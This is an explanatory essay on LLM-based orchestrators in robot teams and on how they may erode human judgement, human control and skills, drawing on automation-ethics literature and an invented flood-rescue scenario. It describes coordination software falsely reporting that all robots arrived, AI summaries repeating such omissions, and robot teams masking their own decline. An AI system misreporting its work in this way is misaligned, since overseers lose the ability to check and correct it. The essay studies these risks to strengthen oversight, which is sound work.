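# Generative AI in robot teams: human judgement, human control and dependence on automation

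## What generative AI does in a robot team, and what the three worries are

A robot team, or multi-robot system, is two or more robots that share a task and coordinate their actions. Warehouses run such teams, and researchers have built others for search and rescue, environmental monitoring and exploration. Since about 2023, engineers have been adding generative AI to them, in the form of models that produce text, code, images or plans. Most of these are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word, or related models that also take in images. With these models, a person can give the team orders in ordinary speech. The three ethical worries concern the role of this person, the supervisor. The model's choices may replace human judgement, people may lose the ability to step in when something goes wrong, and they may come to depend on a system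 they can no longer check or replace.

### Robot teams without a language model

A robot team needs agreed messages and a person or program to send them. For drones, MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol* defines how a ground station uploads a flight plan, a geofence (a boundary on where the drone may fly) and a set of safe points, and how the two sides recover lost messages. Vehicles in factories and warehouses can use VDA 5050, which IFL's *What is the VDA 5050?* describes as an interface between any mobile robot and a fleet controller, with standard content for orders and feedback. Version 3.0.0, from the German car industry's association (VDA, 2026), has separate chapters on orders, actions, zones and the robot's state. Many research robots use a software framework called ROS 2, where long-running commands are called "actions". *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) explains that the sender of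 an action states a goal, gets periodic feedback and can cancel at any time.

Messages of this kind leave almost nothing to interpretation, but they take work to compose. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the work behind a single order to send two drones to a collapsed building while a third relays the radio signal. The operator must find the building's coordinates, plan a route around obstacles for each drone, set up the thermal cameras, choose a height and holding pattern for the relay, and then keep watching and correcting the drones.

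Someone must also decide who makes the team's decisions. In a centralised team, one coordinator holds all the information and assigns the tasks. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) notes that this produces good overall plans but creates a single point of failure. In a decentralised team, the robots share the decisions. A swarm is a team, often large, whose members coordinate mainly through local rules. *CommandSwarm* (2026) attributes the difficulty of operating a swarm to the gap between the user's overall goal and the many small behaviours needed to achieve it.

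### Four jobs for the model

An orchestrator is software that turns a person's stated intent into tasks for each robot in a team. Li and colleagues sort the research by level of control, from dividing up tasks down to issuing motor commands. Sorting it by what the supervisor delegates is more useful for the ethical questions.

The simplest use of generative AI in a robot team is to translate an operator's words into robot commands. Older language interfaces tied each phrase to one routine, which took a lot of manual design and, according to *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), could not handle ambiguous intent. An LLM can handle ambiguous intent. Given a description of a drone's command set, it can turn "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints without training for that task, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*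 (2026). The system in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) uses the model throughout the mission to convert each remark from the operator into a new task, a new obstacle or a changed priority, and a planner then reroutes a drone and a ground robot.

In planning and allocation, the model goes further and supplies tasks that nobody named. In *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025), GPT-4 turned the order "Prepare for the excursion" into fetching a water bottle and fetching a backpack, and gave each task to the robot most likely to succeed. In many designs, the model only parses the order, and a conventional solver does the scheduling. Li and colleagues warn that if the model's version of the order is plausible but wrong, the solver finds the best possible answer to the wrong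 problem. How often models make this mistake depends heavily on the task and the set-up.

A model can also carry messages between robots. Machines from different makers often use different protocols, and Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues (2024) think natural language could bridge them. Their paper, *GPT versus Humans*, used workshops to collect ethical concerns about such teams. In *HEROIC* (2026), a drone and a ground robot coordinate entirely in natural language, but only in simulation so far. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) distinguish communication, which succeeds when useful information arrives in time, from coordination, which succeeds when the robots' decisions stay compatible. Two robots could therefore exchange clear messages and still fail to coordinate, for example by heading for the same doorway.

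Generative AI's remaining job is to explain the team's actions to the supervisor. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype made of five LLM agents, one of which writes a short summary after every command. The supervisor reads the summary as confirmation. The system also stores it and gives it to the coordinating agent as background for the next order, so a mistake could both mislead the supervisor and distort the next plan. These explanations can also draw on images. In the field trial in *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026), a vision-language model looked for hazards in a drone's pictures of a staged disaster with smoke, cones and mannequins.

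Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who built the systems. It covers generative AI and teams of several robots reasonably well, but it covers the human supervisor poorly. In the twelve systems that Li and colleagues compared for readiness, physical tests typically used two to eight robots. Li and colleagues found no study of human intervention that measured how the supervisor's mental load grows with team size.

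### One order, followed to the robots

Suppose a robot team of eight drones and four ground vehicles is searching a flooded district for stranded people. The supervisor says, "Check the school first and stay clear of the power lines." The example is invented, but its main steps resemble those in systems that researchers have built.

Software first turns the speech into text, and the model then uses the text to fill in a form. In Ji and colleagues' system, the form has fields for task type, target, priority, constraints and area. Each field needs an entry, even if the supervisor didn't supply one.

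The district has two schools, and everyone in the control room knows she meant the one that serves as an evacuation point, but the model has to choose one to enter in the plan. It also has to choose what "check" means, which could be flying over the roof, scanning the windows with a thermal camera or sending a vehicle to the door. "First" is harder to interpret, because it might mean holding all other work until the school is done, or sending a few robots there while the rest begin elsewhere. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) uses a plan format in which these two readings differ by a single label, "sequence" or "parallel".

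"Stay clear" doesn't specify a distance in metres or whether the order applies to the ground vehicles, which matters because a fallen line can electrify the water. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses a similar problem, the command "Stay away" without saying from what. There the LLM could work out the missing object by comparing a person's demonstration of the movement with the shortest path. The flood supervisor has demonstrated nothing, so a figure of, say, 30 metres comes from the model or from a default that an engineer set.

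The model then divides the work. It assigns three drones and one vehicle to the school, which also determines what the other eight robots do and which streets wait. The nursing home by the river, which the supervisor did not mention, goes to the end of the queue.

From here conventional software takes over. A path planner computes collision-free routes, and it can also alter the order. In Tuzov and colleagues' simulation of twenty robots, the planner replaced a blocked destination with a free one. In the designs of Merritt and colleagues and of Ji and colleagues, the supervisor now sees the plan and must confirm it. The drones then receive waypoints in much the same kind of message as they would without a language model.

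Two more gaps appear during the flight. A drone's camera picks up a power line lying across the school road, and the model must apply "stay clear" to a situation the order didn't cover. Later, a summary on the screen reports that the school was checked and nobody was found, but it does not specify what counted as checked. Tuzov and colleagues logged a case in which the coordination software reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting point, because a revised plan had dropped that robot from the list the software used to check arrivals. No language model wrote that message, but a model summarising such a log would repeat the omission in fluent prose.

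A human drone pilot would fill many of the same gaps, as people normally do when work is delegated to them. But a pilot would probably ask "which school?" and would answer for the choice afterwards. Orchestrators can ask too. The plan format of Tuzov and colleagues allows a response that takes no action and gives a reason for referring the matter back. *Distill* (2026) tries to help people state their intent more clearly in the first place. Filling a gap is no fault in itself, but it matters whether the supervisor would have wanted to make that choice herself and whether she can see that the software has made it. A 30-metre band, for example, is easier for her to notice and object to when it is drawn on her map than when the number is buried in a file.

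### Judgement, control and dependence

Human judgement is replaced when the model's output determines a choice that requires weighing one good against another, such as the school against the nursing home, and no person has weighed them. This can happen even when a supervisor approves the plan, because the supervisor may not notice that it contains a choice.

Loss of control concerns whether anyone can still intervene in time, so speed matters as much as the authority to intervene. Only two of the twelve systems in Li and colleagues' comparison came with timings for a single decision. One took about 0.5 to 1.8 seconds, and the other, which reassigned work between factory robots, took 19.4 seconds on average. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover almost 200 metres in that time. A stop command that has to pass through the model may therefore arrive too late. A cancel command that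 goes straight to the robot, as ROS 2 allows, avoids that wait.

Over-dependence concerns whether people could still do the work, or check it, without the model. The worry is that they will keep relying on the model after they can no longer check its work. Reliance alone is harmless and is usually the purpose of a tool. Nguyen and colleagues include it in their test of success, which is that people can "anticipate, rely on, and override the fleet".

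Each of the three problems can occur without the others. One supervisor might be able to halt any drone instantly and have a crew that practises manual search every week, but never learn that the plan put the nursing home last. Only human judgement is missing in her case. A second might set every priority and distance by hand and have a well-trained crew, but lose the radio link behind a hill. She has then lost control, although no model was involved. A third might weigh every option the model offers and have a working stop button, but depend on the model because nobody on her shift could divide a district among twelve robots unaided. If the remote server that runs the model fails, she can bring the drones home safely, but the search has to end.

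The three worries can also make one another worse. A supervisor who accepts the model's priorities day after day gets less practice at setting them and becomes worse at recognising a bad plan. She then still has a formal veto, but uses it late or not at all. The process can start in other ways too, for instance when a team grows so large that nobody can follow it and the supervisor leaves the choices to the model because she has no time to make them. These are hypotheses about how people behave, so studying how the software works cannot confirm them.

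### Words for the supervisor's position

Research on automation has a settled vocabulary for the person's part, most of it older than generative AI.

| Term | Meaning | In the flood search |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The person must approve each action | No drone leaves for the school until the supervisor presses "confirm" |
| Human on the loop | The person can veto actions as they happen | The drones leave at once, and she can call back any of them |
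| Human out of the loop | The person neither approves nor vetoes | She learns where the drones went from the final summary |
| Situation awareness | Knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next | She knows that drone 5 is low on power, that it alone watches the school roof, and that it will turn back in four minutes |
| Automation complacency | Checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures slip past | After thirty accurate summaries she stops comparing them with the video, and misses the one that leaves out the gymnasium |
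| Automation bias | Following automated advice in place of one's own search and judgement, by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag | The software marks a street as empty and she sends nobody, although a caller has reported people there |
| Deskilling | Loss of the ability to do a task by hand after a machine has taken it over | With the model offline, the crew cannot draw up a search plan on a paper map |

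The three "loop" terms describe an arrangement, and the other four describe what goes on in the person who occupies it. A supervisor can be in the loop, press "confirm" every time and still be complacent. Requiring explicit confirmation and then running exactly the approved code prevents the robots from running anything other than the approved plan, but it doesn't stop a mistake that the operator approved without noticing. Ji and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that this procedure completely removes the risk of errors from the LLM during execution. Merritt and colleagues are more careful, and warn that strong alerts can improve performance in the short run while narrowing the supervisor's attention.

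### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can show how judgement or control might erode and what conditions this would require, but not how often it happens. Expert workshops and risk assessments record what informed people expect to go wrong. They are useful for finding concerns that a designer has overlooked, but not for ranking them by likelihood.

Experiments on people give the best evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can vary the reliability of the automation or the number of robots and measure what the supervisor misses. However, the tasks tend to be short and artificial, and much of this work predates language models. Tests of the models themselves measure how often a plan is wrong. All three worries also depend on whether a supervisor would have caught the error, which these tests do not measure.

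Accident reports describe real machines and real harm, often in more detail than any experiment. They can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they seldom include the number of similar operations that ended well, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Military trials and operations involve some of the largest robot teams outside the laboratory, but most accounts of them come from armed forces and manufacturers, who have reasons to exaggerate or play down what their systems do alone.

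## The theoretical arguments: why judgement and control are said to erode

Theory about the supervisor's job began in factories, about four decades before the LLM orchestrator. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked why automating an industrial process can leave its human operator with a harder job. Her argument is psychological and concerns what people can still do once a machine does the routine work. Later writers added moral arguments about who is responsible for the result. The psychological and moral arguments are connected because it is hard to fairly blame someone for failing at a job that nobody could have done.

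### Bainbridge's argument

Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The machine takes over the routine work, since that is the part designers know how to automate.
2. The person keeps two jobs: watching the machine, and rescuing the process when the machine fails.
3. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong.
4. Rescue takes skill and a current picture of the process, and people keep both only by doing the routine work.
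5. So the more reliable the automation, the less ready the person is when it finally needs her.

Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

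The claim about skill applies to manual control as well as to thinking. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only watched the process for a long time may have become a beginner again. She also lacks the sense of the plant's current state that manual operators built up by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. She takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

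Steps 1 and 2 describe a way of designing systems, and anyone can check whether a given system fits. Steps 3 and 4 are empirical claims about people, and only experiments can establish how fast attention fades, which skills decay and how much practice preserves them. Bainbridge cited research for parts of this but also relied on reasoning and on observations from industry. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three domains to identify where her ironies persist.

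The flood search fits the argument imperfectly, because its supervisor has radio calls, video and a new summary after every command, rather than a single quiet dial to watch. If she misses a failure, it is more likely because other tasks compete for her attention, and that explanation has to be tested in its own experiments. The argument about lost skill also fits imperfectly. Bainbridge worried about the generation that would come after the former manual operators, but there may never have been a generation that divided a district among twelve robots by hand. The skill an incident commander has, and could lose, is dividing a district among human crews.

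Not all of Bainbridge's own sources suggest that automation erodes judgement and control. In one study that she cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported shallower planning in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, but more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency. She also quotes a remark from 1972 that people let the computer do most of the work assignment when loads were light, but stepped in and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This is the opposite of the worry that an overloaded supervisor will leave decisions to the model. The computers of 1972 had little in common with an LLM, so the remark does not settle how workload affects people's reliance on orchestrators, but the effect could go either way.

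If a computer decides faster than its human supervisor and weighs more variables, she cannot verify its decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far her judgement can be trusted, and Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. This is only partly true of supervising an orchestrator. No supervisor can recompute twelve collision-free routes, but she could judge the nursing home's place in the queue within seconds, and probably better than the model, as long as the screen shows her the queue.

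### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she suitably controls, which requires that she know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from its manual what it will do, so she is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves otherwise. Matthias argues that this division of responsibility fails for machines that learn. One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that records which kinds of terrain were easy to cross and steers by those records. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not command it to do so, and the programmer can reply that the choice depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. Neither had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concludes that, because society will not give up such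 machines, it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the gap to argue for prohibition. He argues that in a just war it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death, partly because grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons. He considers holding the designer, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon, and finds none of these options satisfactory. He concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

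Suppose that residents of the nursing home drown while the drones circle the school. The supervisor did not know that the plan put the home last, the model's developer had never heard of the district, and the engineer who designed the form did not rank any buildings. Matthias's reasoning would excuse each of them, but it fits this case only loosely. His hardest cases involve machines that keep learning as they work, whereas developers usually fix an LLM's parameters before anyone deploys it. His point that people can discover what a neural network has learned only by testing its behaviour still applies. Sparrow has in mind machines that act on ends of their own, and he accepts that ordinary fire-and-forget weapons raise no new ethical question. An orchestrator that fills in a form is closer to those weapons. Sparrow's premise about just war also does not transfer directly to a rescue. In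 civil life, as Matthias notes, societies already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault and spread the cost through taxes and insurance.

The gap is also narrower than Matthias claims. The engineer could not have predicted this particular mistake, but she could easily have predicted that a model would sometimes fill in a form badly. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss this kind of statistical knowledge on the grounds that it doesn't guarantee against errors. A driver who knows that her brakes are failing is responsible for the crash even if she couldn't have said at which bend it would happen. Ordinary negligence therefore covers a good part of the gap, leaving the errors that nobody had reason to expect.

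Some critics deny that there is any responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent presupposition. One could put this objection as a dilemma: if the machine really decides, it should be able to answer for its decision, and if it doesn't, the decision belongs to the people who built and used it. Nobody thinks an orchestrator could answer for the nursing home, so people must. This closes the gap in principle, but someone still has to work out how much of the decision belongs to the developer, the engineer, the city that bought the system and the supervisor, when each contributed a little.

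Another reply is to assign responsibility beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a related proposal, that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack. They agree that control does not require a person close by in space and time, but doubt that the procedures are enough. The commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the law in that particular place, the security of its software and the training of its operators, and she may be unable to do this even if she has accepted responsibility.

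In the flood example, the head of the city's emergency service might sign such a commitment at the start of the season. The relatives would then have someone to question, and she would have a reason to demand tests before signing. But if she doesn't understand how the orchestrator treats places that nobody mentions, her signature won't stop it from putting the nursing home last.

### Tracking and tracing

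Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons that many governments endorsed before anyone had defined it in detail. Their definition draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It sets two necessary conditions. Having a person in the loop does not by itself satisfy either of them, since that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on.

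Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. The two philosophers illustrate a failure of this condition with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were good, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

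The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

One way to apply the tracking test is to compare two versions of the flood, one in which a bus evacuated the nursing home this morning and one in which forty people who cannot walk are still on the ground floor. The supervisor gives the same order in both. If the orchestrator puts the home last both times, perhaps because it ranks places by whether the order mentions them, it is not tracking the reason that matters, even in the version where the home is empty and the plan does no harm. Engineers can run this comparison before a deployment by changing one fact at a time. A plan that stays the same because nobody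 connected the orchestrator to the list of evacuated buildings also fails, since the test applies to the whole arrangement of people, software and interfaces.

The relevant reasons need not be the supervisor's own. An engineer's 30-metre default may track a good reason, keeping rotors away from cables, which the supervisor shares without having thought about it. This makes the condition workable for a system shaped by many people, but it does not settle conflicts between their reasons. If the supervisor would put children first and city policy puts people who cannot walk first, somebody has to decide which reason is relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that the responsiveness required will vary with the setting.

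Tracing can fail without anyone behaving badly. Suppose the engineer knows the orchestrator ignores places the order leaves out, but assumes the supervisor will catch any omission. The supervisor knows she will answer for the search, but believes the software takes vulnerable residents into account. Neither has both the understanding and the sense of being answerable, so nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap. Unlike Matthias's gap, this one can be closed by training the supervisor or making the engineer answerable.

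Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it in this sense, which is why she is culpable.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame may not fall where it should. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for cases in which a person is blamed despite having had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

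Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that should have stayed on. Headlines blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish does not deny that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that public accounts singled them out and passed over the managers, designers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do.

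Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form straight after a well-publicised accident in which the operator had some visible part.

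A death at the nursing home would meet both descriptions. It would be news the same evening, and the log would record that the supervisor pressed "confirm". The designers added the confirmation step to keep her in control, but it would become the evidence against her. Assigning responsibility in advance could also leave her with the blame if the city assigned it to whoever was on shift. Champagne and Tonkens's requirement of high standing matters here because a senior official can refuse to buy the system and a shift supervisor usually cannot.

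Elish's evidence is a handful of accidents and the mostly American media coverage of them, so it can't show how often operators become crumple zones. If the supervisor had the time, information and authority to reorder the queue but didn't look, she was negligent, and calling her a crumple zone would excuse her too easily.

### If the machine decides better

A serious objection to these arguments is that keeping human judgement may lead to worse results. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an orchestrator working alone reaches 95 of every 100 stranded people in time and a good supervisor reaches 90. Relying on the supervisor then means that five more people in every 100 are not reached in time. Bainbridge herself assumed that automation is there because it does the job better, and Elish credits highly automated systems with making air travel much safer. Sparrow grants that human approval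 of each lethal decision would avoid the problem he raises for some time, but expects the approver to become a handicap as battle speeds up. Tests would have to show whether any LLM orchestrator outperforms a good supervisor. The argument about principle still matters, because a defence of human judgement that depends on the machine being bad will fail when the machine improves.

Several common reasons for having a person decide fail in this example. One is that people judge better, which is false here. Another is that we want someone to blame, but nobody could justify that to the five people who would die as a result. A third, which Sparrow's critics discuss alongside his own argument, is that machines cannot act for the right reasons, but someone stranded on a roof in rising water has little reason to care whether the drone does.

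The argument from respect is more serious, at least in war. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow objects that killing enemy soldiers with autonomous weapons fails to show them respect. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, published the same year, argues that the difference from accepted weapons is illusory. In a rescue, the best way to respect people is to reach them, so the objection loses most of its force there, whoever is right about killing.

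Other reasons for human control remain. The first is that ninety-five out of a hundred is better only if the number of people reached is the right measure. A plan might reach more people by leaving those who cannot walk until last, because each of them takes longer to move. The record of rescues cannot show whether that is acceptable, so a person has to judge it. A city council could do so before a flood, and with more care, so this reason supports human authority over the aims of the search much more than it supports a "confirm" button on every plan.

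Bainbridge's point about skill also still holds, as a reason to keep crews in practice in case the system fails. The orchestrator's record on floods comes from conditions it could handle, with a working server. When the server fails, the relevant comparison is between a practised crew and an unpractised one. Practice takes time and effort, and how much is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails and how badly the crew would do without it.

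Relatives still deserve an explanation. Giving one requires good records and a named person who understands them, but that person need not have made the plan.

A person and a machine together can do better than either alone only if the person can tell the machine's good plans from its bad ones. If the person overrides good plans as often as bad ones, the overrides make the team perform worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance got worse with computer assistance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

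### What a team adds

Matthias's paper describes an early version of the team problem, in which a single controller runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. A person can easily follow any one lift but cannot supervise the whole group in real time, because the controller works too fast and handles too many variables.

Robots that reassign work among themselves pose a difficulty beyond speed, because their individual changes can add up to an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose the flood plan was good and drone 6 was due at the nursing home in ten minutes. Drone 5 runs low on power, so drone 6 takes its place above the school. A ground vehicle meets deep water on the river road and turns back. Another drone detects heat in a car park, and the two nearest robots go to look. Forty minutes later, no robot has visited the nursing home. Each change was sensible and the supervisor could have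 vetoed any of them, but none was a decision to leave the nursing home until last. To object, she would have had to work out their combined effect as they happened.

How often this occurs must depend on the design. If a centralised orchestrator produces one plan and waits for approval, a person can reject the plan, at least until the orchestrator starts replanning. With a decentralised team, there may never be such an opportunity. Large human organisations have a similar difficulty, which Elish, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, discusses as the problem of many hands. But in a human crew, anyone who knows the district may radio in to ask about the nursing home, while a robot will do so only if an engineer has designed it to.

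A team can also hide its own decline. Bainbridge warned that automatic control may camouflage a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Robots that cover for a lost member do the opposite. The map still shows every street as assigned, while the time between visits grows. (Common-mode failure, in which one shared fault affects many robots together, is at least easier to notice when it stops them all.)

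Tracking and tracing therefore have to hold for the team as a whole. Every drone may avoid the power lines and search its own street properly while the team neglects the people in most danger. Somebody must also understand how the robots' choices combine. The drone's manufacturer and the model's developer may not understand this, since each knows only one part.

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, compare two approaches to controlling systems built on foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as LLMs. In supervisory control, as engineers usually understand it, a person sets the task, watches and intervenes. In human–machine teaming, the person and the system work on the task together and adjust to each other. Supervisory control suits a robot team poorly when there is no distinct decision to veto. Bainbridge's argument seems to favour teaming,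 because a supervisor who keeps settling priorities with the orchestrator keeps practising the judgement she will need if it fails.

Teaming makes responsibility hard to assign afterwards. If the operator and the orchestrator worked out the queue together over forty exchanges, it is unclear who put the nursing home last, and on Elish's account the blame would probably go to the operator. Bainbridge anticipated part of this problem when she wrote that, unless the person knows which tasks the computer is handling and how, the problems are those of a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility.

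However, people can also exercise control before the mission. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight and include both advance and real-time actions in control. Before launch, the supervisor could require that no care home wait more than twenty minutes for a first visit. This rule applies to the outcome, so it holds however the robots divide the work, provided that the software can detect a coming breach and that someone anticipated the need for a rule about care homes.

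## What experts and language models foresaw in workshops and risk assessments

A rule that no care home may wait more than twenty minutes protects the residents only if somebody thinks of it before the launch. Researchers have tried to organise such foresight through workshops, in which experts discuss a scenario and list their concerns, and through formal risk assessments, in which a team works through set categories of harm and rates each entry.

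In *GPT versus Humans*, the workshop study closest to this subject, Rousi and colleagues compared the concerns of human experts with those a language model produced. Two themes, both from the model, match the worries about human judgement and dependence on automation almost word for word.

### Two vacuum cleaners and a robot arm

The human half of the study consists of two workshops held in 2023. Rousi, Samani and colleagues (2024) had already reported them in detail in *Business and ethical concerns in domestic Conversational Generative AI-empowered multi-robot systems*. Eleven researchers took part, nine men and two women, with eight at each workshop and five attending both. All had doctorates, in fields ranging from robotics and software engineering to cognitive science and social ethics.

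The participants discussed a household that already owns two cleaning robots of the same make and adds a robot arm from another manufacturer. All the robots use conversational AI and have to cooperate. The participants spent half an hour writing down ethical concerns on their own and then compared notes. The February workshop took place in person over two days. The June workshop took place on Zoom and lasted one or two hours (the paper gives both figures). It followed a grid that the group had built from the February results. The grid set the layers of the technology, from sensors to networks, against safety, security and society.

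The team then sorted the notes into themes and counted the mentions of each. Human oversight had 5 of the 61 mentions in the first workshop, or 8.2%. Communication had 17 and cooperation 10, partly because the experts imagined robots from competing companies misleading or obstructing each other. In the second workshop, human oversight had 4 of about 80 mentions, or 5%. The difference of one mention is too small to be meaningful, and the percentage fell mainly because the total grew.

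The experts foresaw a loss of control. Four mentions in the second workshop came under the theme "human versus machine", which included the prospect of systems that people eventually cannot control. Rousi and colleagues detect some "techno-paranoia" in this theme. The first workshop described a more specific scenario. The owner talks to the robots in ordinary language while the robots communicate with one another on a different level, so they may collect and share data without the owner's knowledge. In the flood search, the equivalent would be a supervisor who reads fluent summaries but never sees the messages the drones use to trade assignments.

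The experts were also suspicious of manufacturers, which affected what they wrote about judgement and dependence. They worried that a robot would rank its goals to suit its manufacturer rather than its owner. They also raised "lock-in", where a household has to stay logged in to a particular company's systems. Lock-in is dependence on a supplier, which is part of the worry about systems that people cannot replace. Loss of skill is a separate concern, and a scenario about housework gives people little reason to think of it, because most households could easily relearn a chore such as vacuuming.

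### What the agents added

For the third workshop, Rousi and colleagues used software agents running on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT. Two teams of three agents debated the ethics of a robot project, and another agent acted as judge. The agents produced 103 ideas. The themes included "replacing human judgement" and "dependence on technology", which both came from one team. The other team also mentioned a "potential loss of human judgment" in a critique. Rousi and colleagues report that their human experts never raised over-dependence.

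They infer that people should keep helping to operate a robot team even where it could run without them, because this keeps people aware of what is going on and able to devise alternatives. In the flood search, the supervisor might rank the first few buildings herself on every shift, although the orchestrator could do it for her.

This resembles Bainbridge's argument about skill and is plausible for the same reasons. But the workshop provides no evidence for it, because nobody there operated a robot or lost a skill. Taken at face value, the finding is slight evidence against the recommendation, because a model's output included a concern that eleven researchers had missed.

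### Problems with the comparison

The model probably did not find something people tend to miss, because the two halves of the study differed in more than who took part. The experts considered a particular house with particular robots, whereas Rousi and colleagues kept the agents' project description general. A general description tends to prompt general concerns, such as "dependence on technology". They also had the team that produced the two themes debate for 15 rounds and the other team for only 5, so the themes may simply have come from the longer debate.

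Even the size of this imbalance is uncertain, because the paper gives different counts of agents and rounds in different places. The abstract gives a total of seven agents but describes them as "two teams of 6 agents plus one judge", which, read literally, would be thirteen.

The expert workshops also have weaknesses. The authors took part as experts, and the research team also planned the workshops and sorted the results into themes. They had put two brands of robot in one house, so it is not surprising that communication between robots ranked highest. An earlier workshop by the same group kept these roles further apart. In *Beyond 100 Ethical Concerns in the Development of Robot-to-Robot Cooperation* (Rousi, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2022), ten researchers listed 149 concerns and an external researcher analysed the list.

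The fact that none of the eleven experts mentioned over-dependence is also weak evidence that experts in general overlook it. If one expert in ten would raise it unprompted, and the eleven thought independently, the chance that none of them raised it would be about 31% (0.9¹¹). Discussion could raise or lower that figure, but a group this small can easily miss a fairly common idea.

According to the abstract, the GPT-3.5 agents emphasised concerns already present in AI ethics guidelines, while the people put more weight on deviance, data privacy, bias and unethical corporate conduct. One would expect this of a model trained on published text, which has included warnings about reliance on automation for decades. The agents' output is therefore probably closer to a summary of earlier human writing than to an independent second opinion. A designer can still use it to check a panel's list for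 gaps with little effort, but it does not corroborate the guidelines if it was derived from them. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. A newer one might well give more specific answers, but it would have been trained on the same literature.

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same scenario and the same amount of time. It would also repeat the model's debate many times to see which themes recur. The people sorting the ideas would not know whether each one came from a person or a model.

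*GPT versus Humans*, by Rousi and colleagues, does not seem to have been published in a journal. In March 2026, the University of Hertfordshire's record still listed it as "Other contribution" and named no journal. Rousi and colleagues published the household study in the proceedings of a software-business conference held in Finland.

Both papers were steps towards MORUL, a model meant to make developers of robot teams more aware of moral questions. It sorts concerns by the part of the system they affect, by type (safety, security or society), and by the stage at which developers should examine them. Sorting by stage is sensible because, as Rousi and colleagues accept, nobody can foresee every ethical problem when a system is still a concept. They point out that the problems of social media became clear only after wide adoption. Where robots learn quickly during use, they propose "pit-stops",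 at which the system halts so that people can inspect what it has learned. They promised later papers with working demonstrations of MORUL, but none seems to have appeared, so it remains unknown whether using the model would change what developers build.

### Ethical risk assessment

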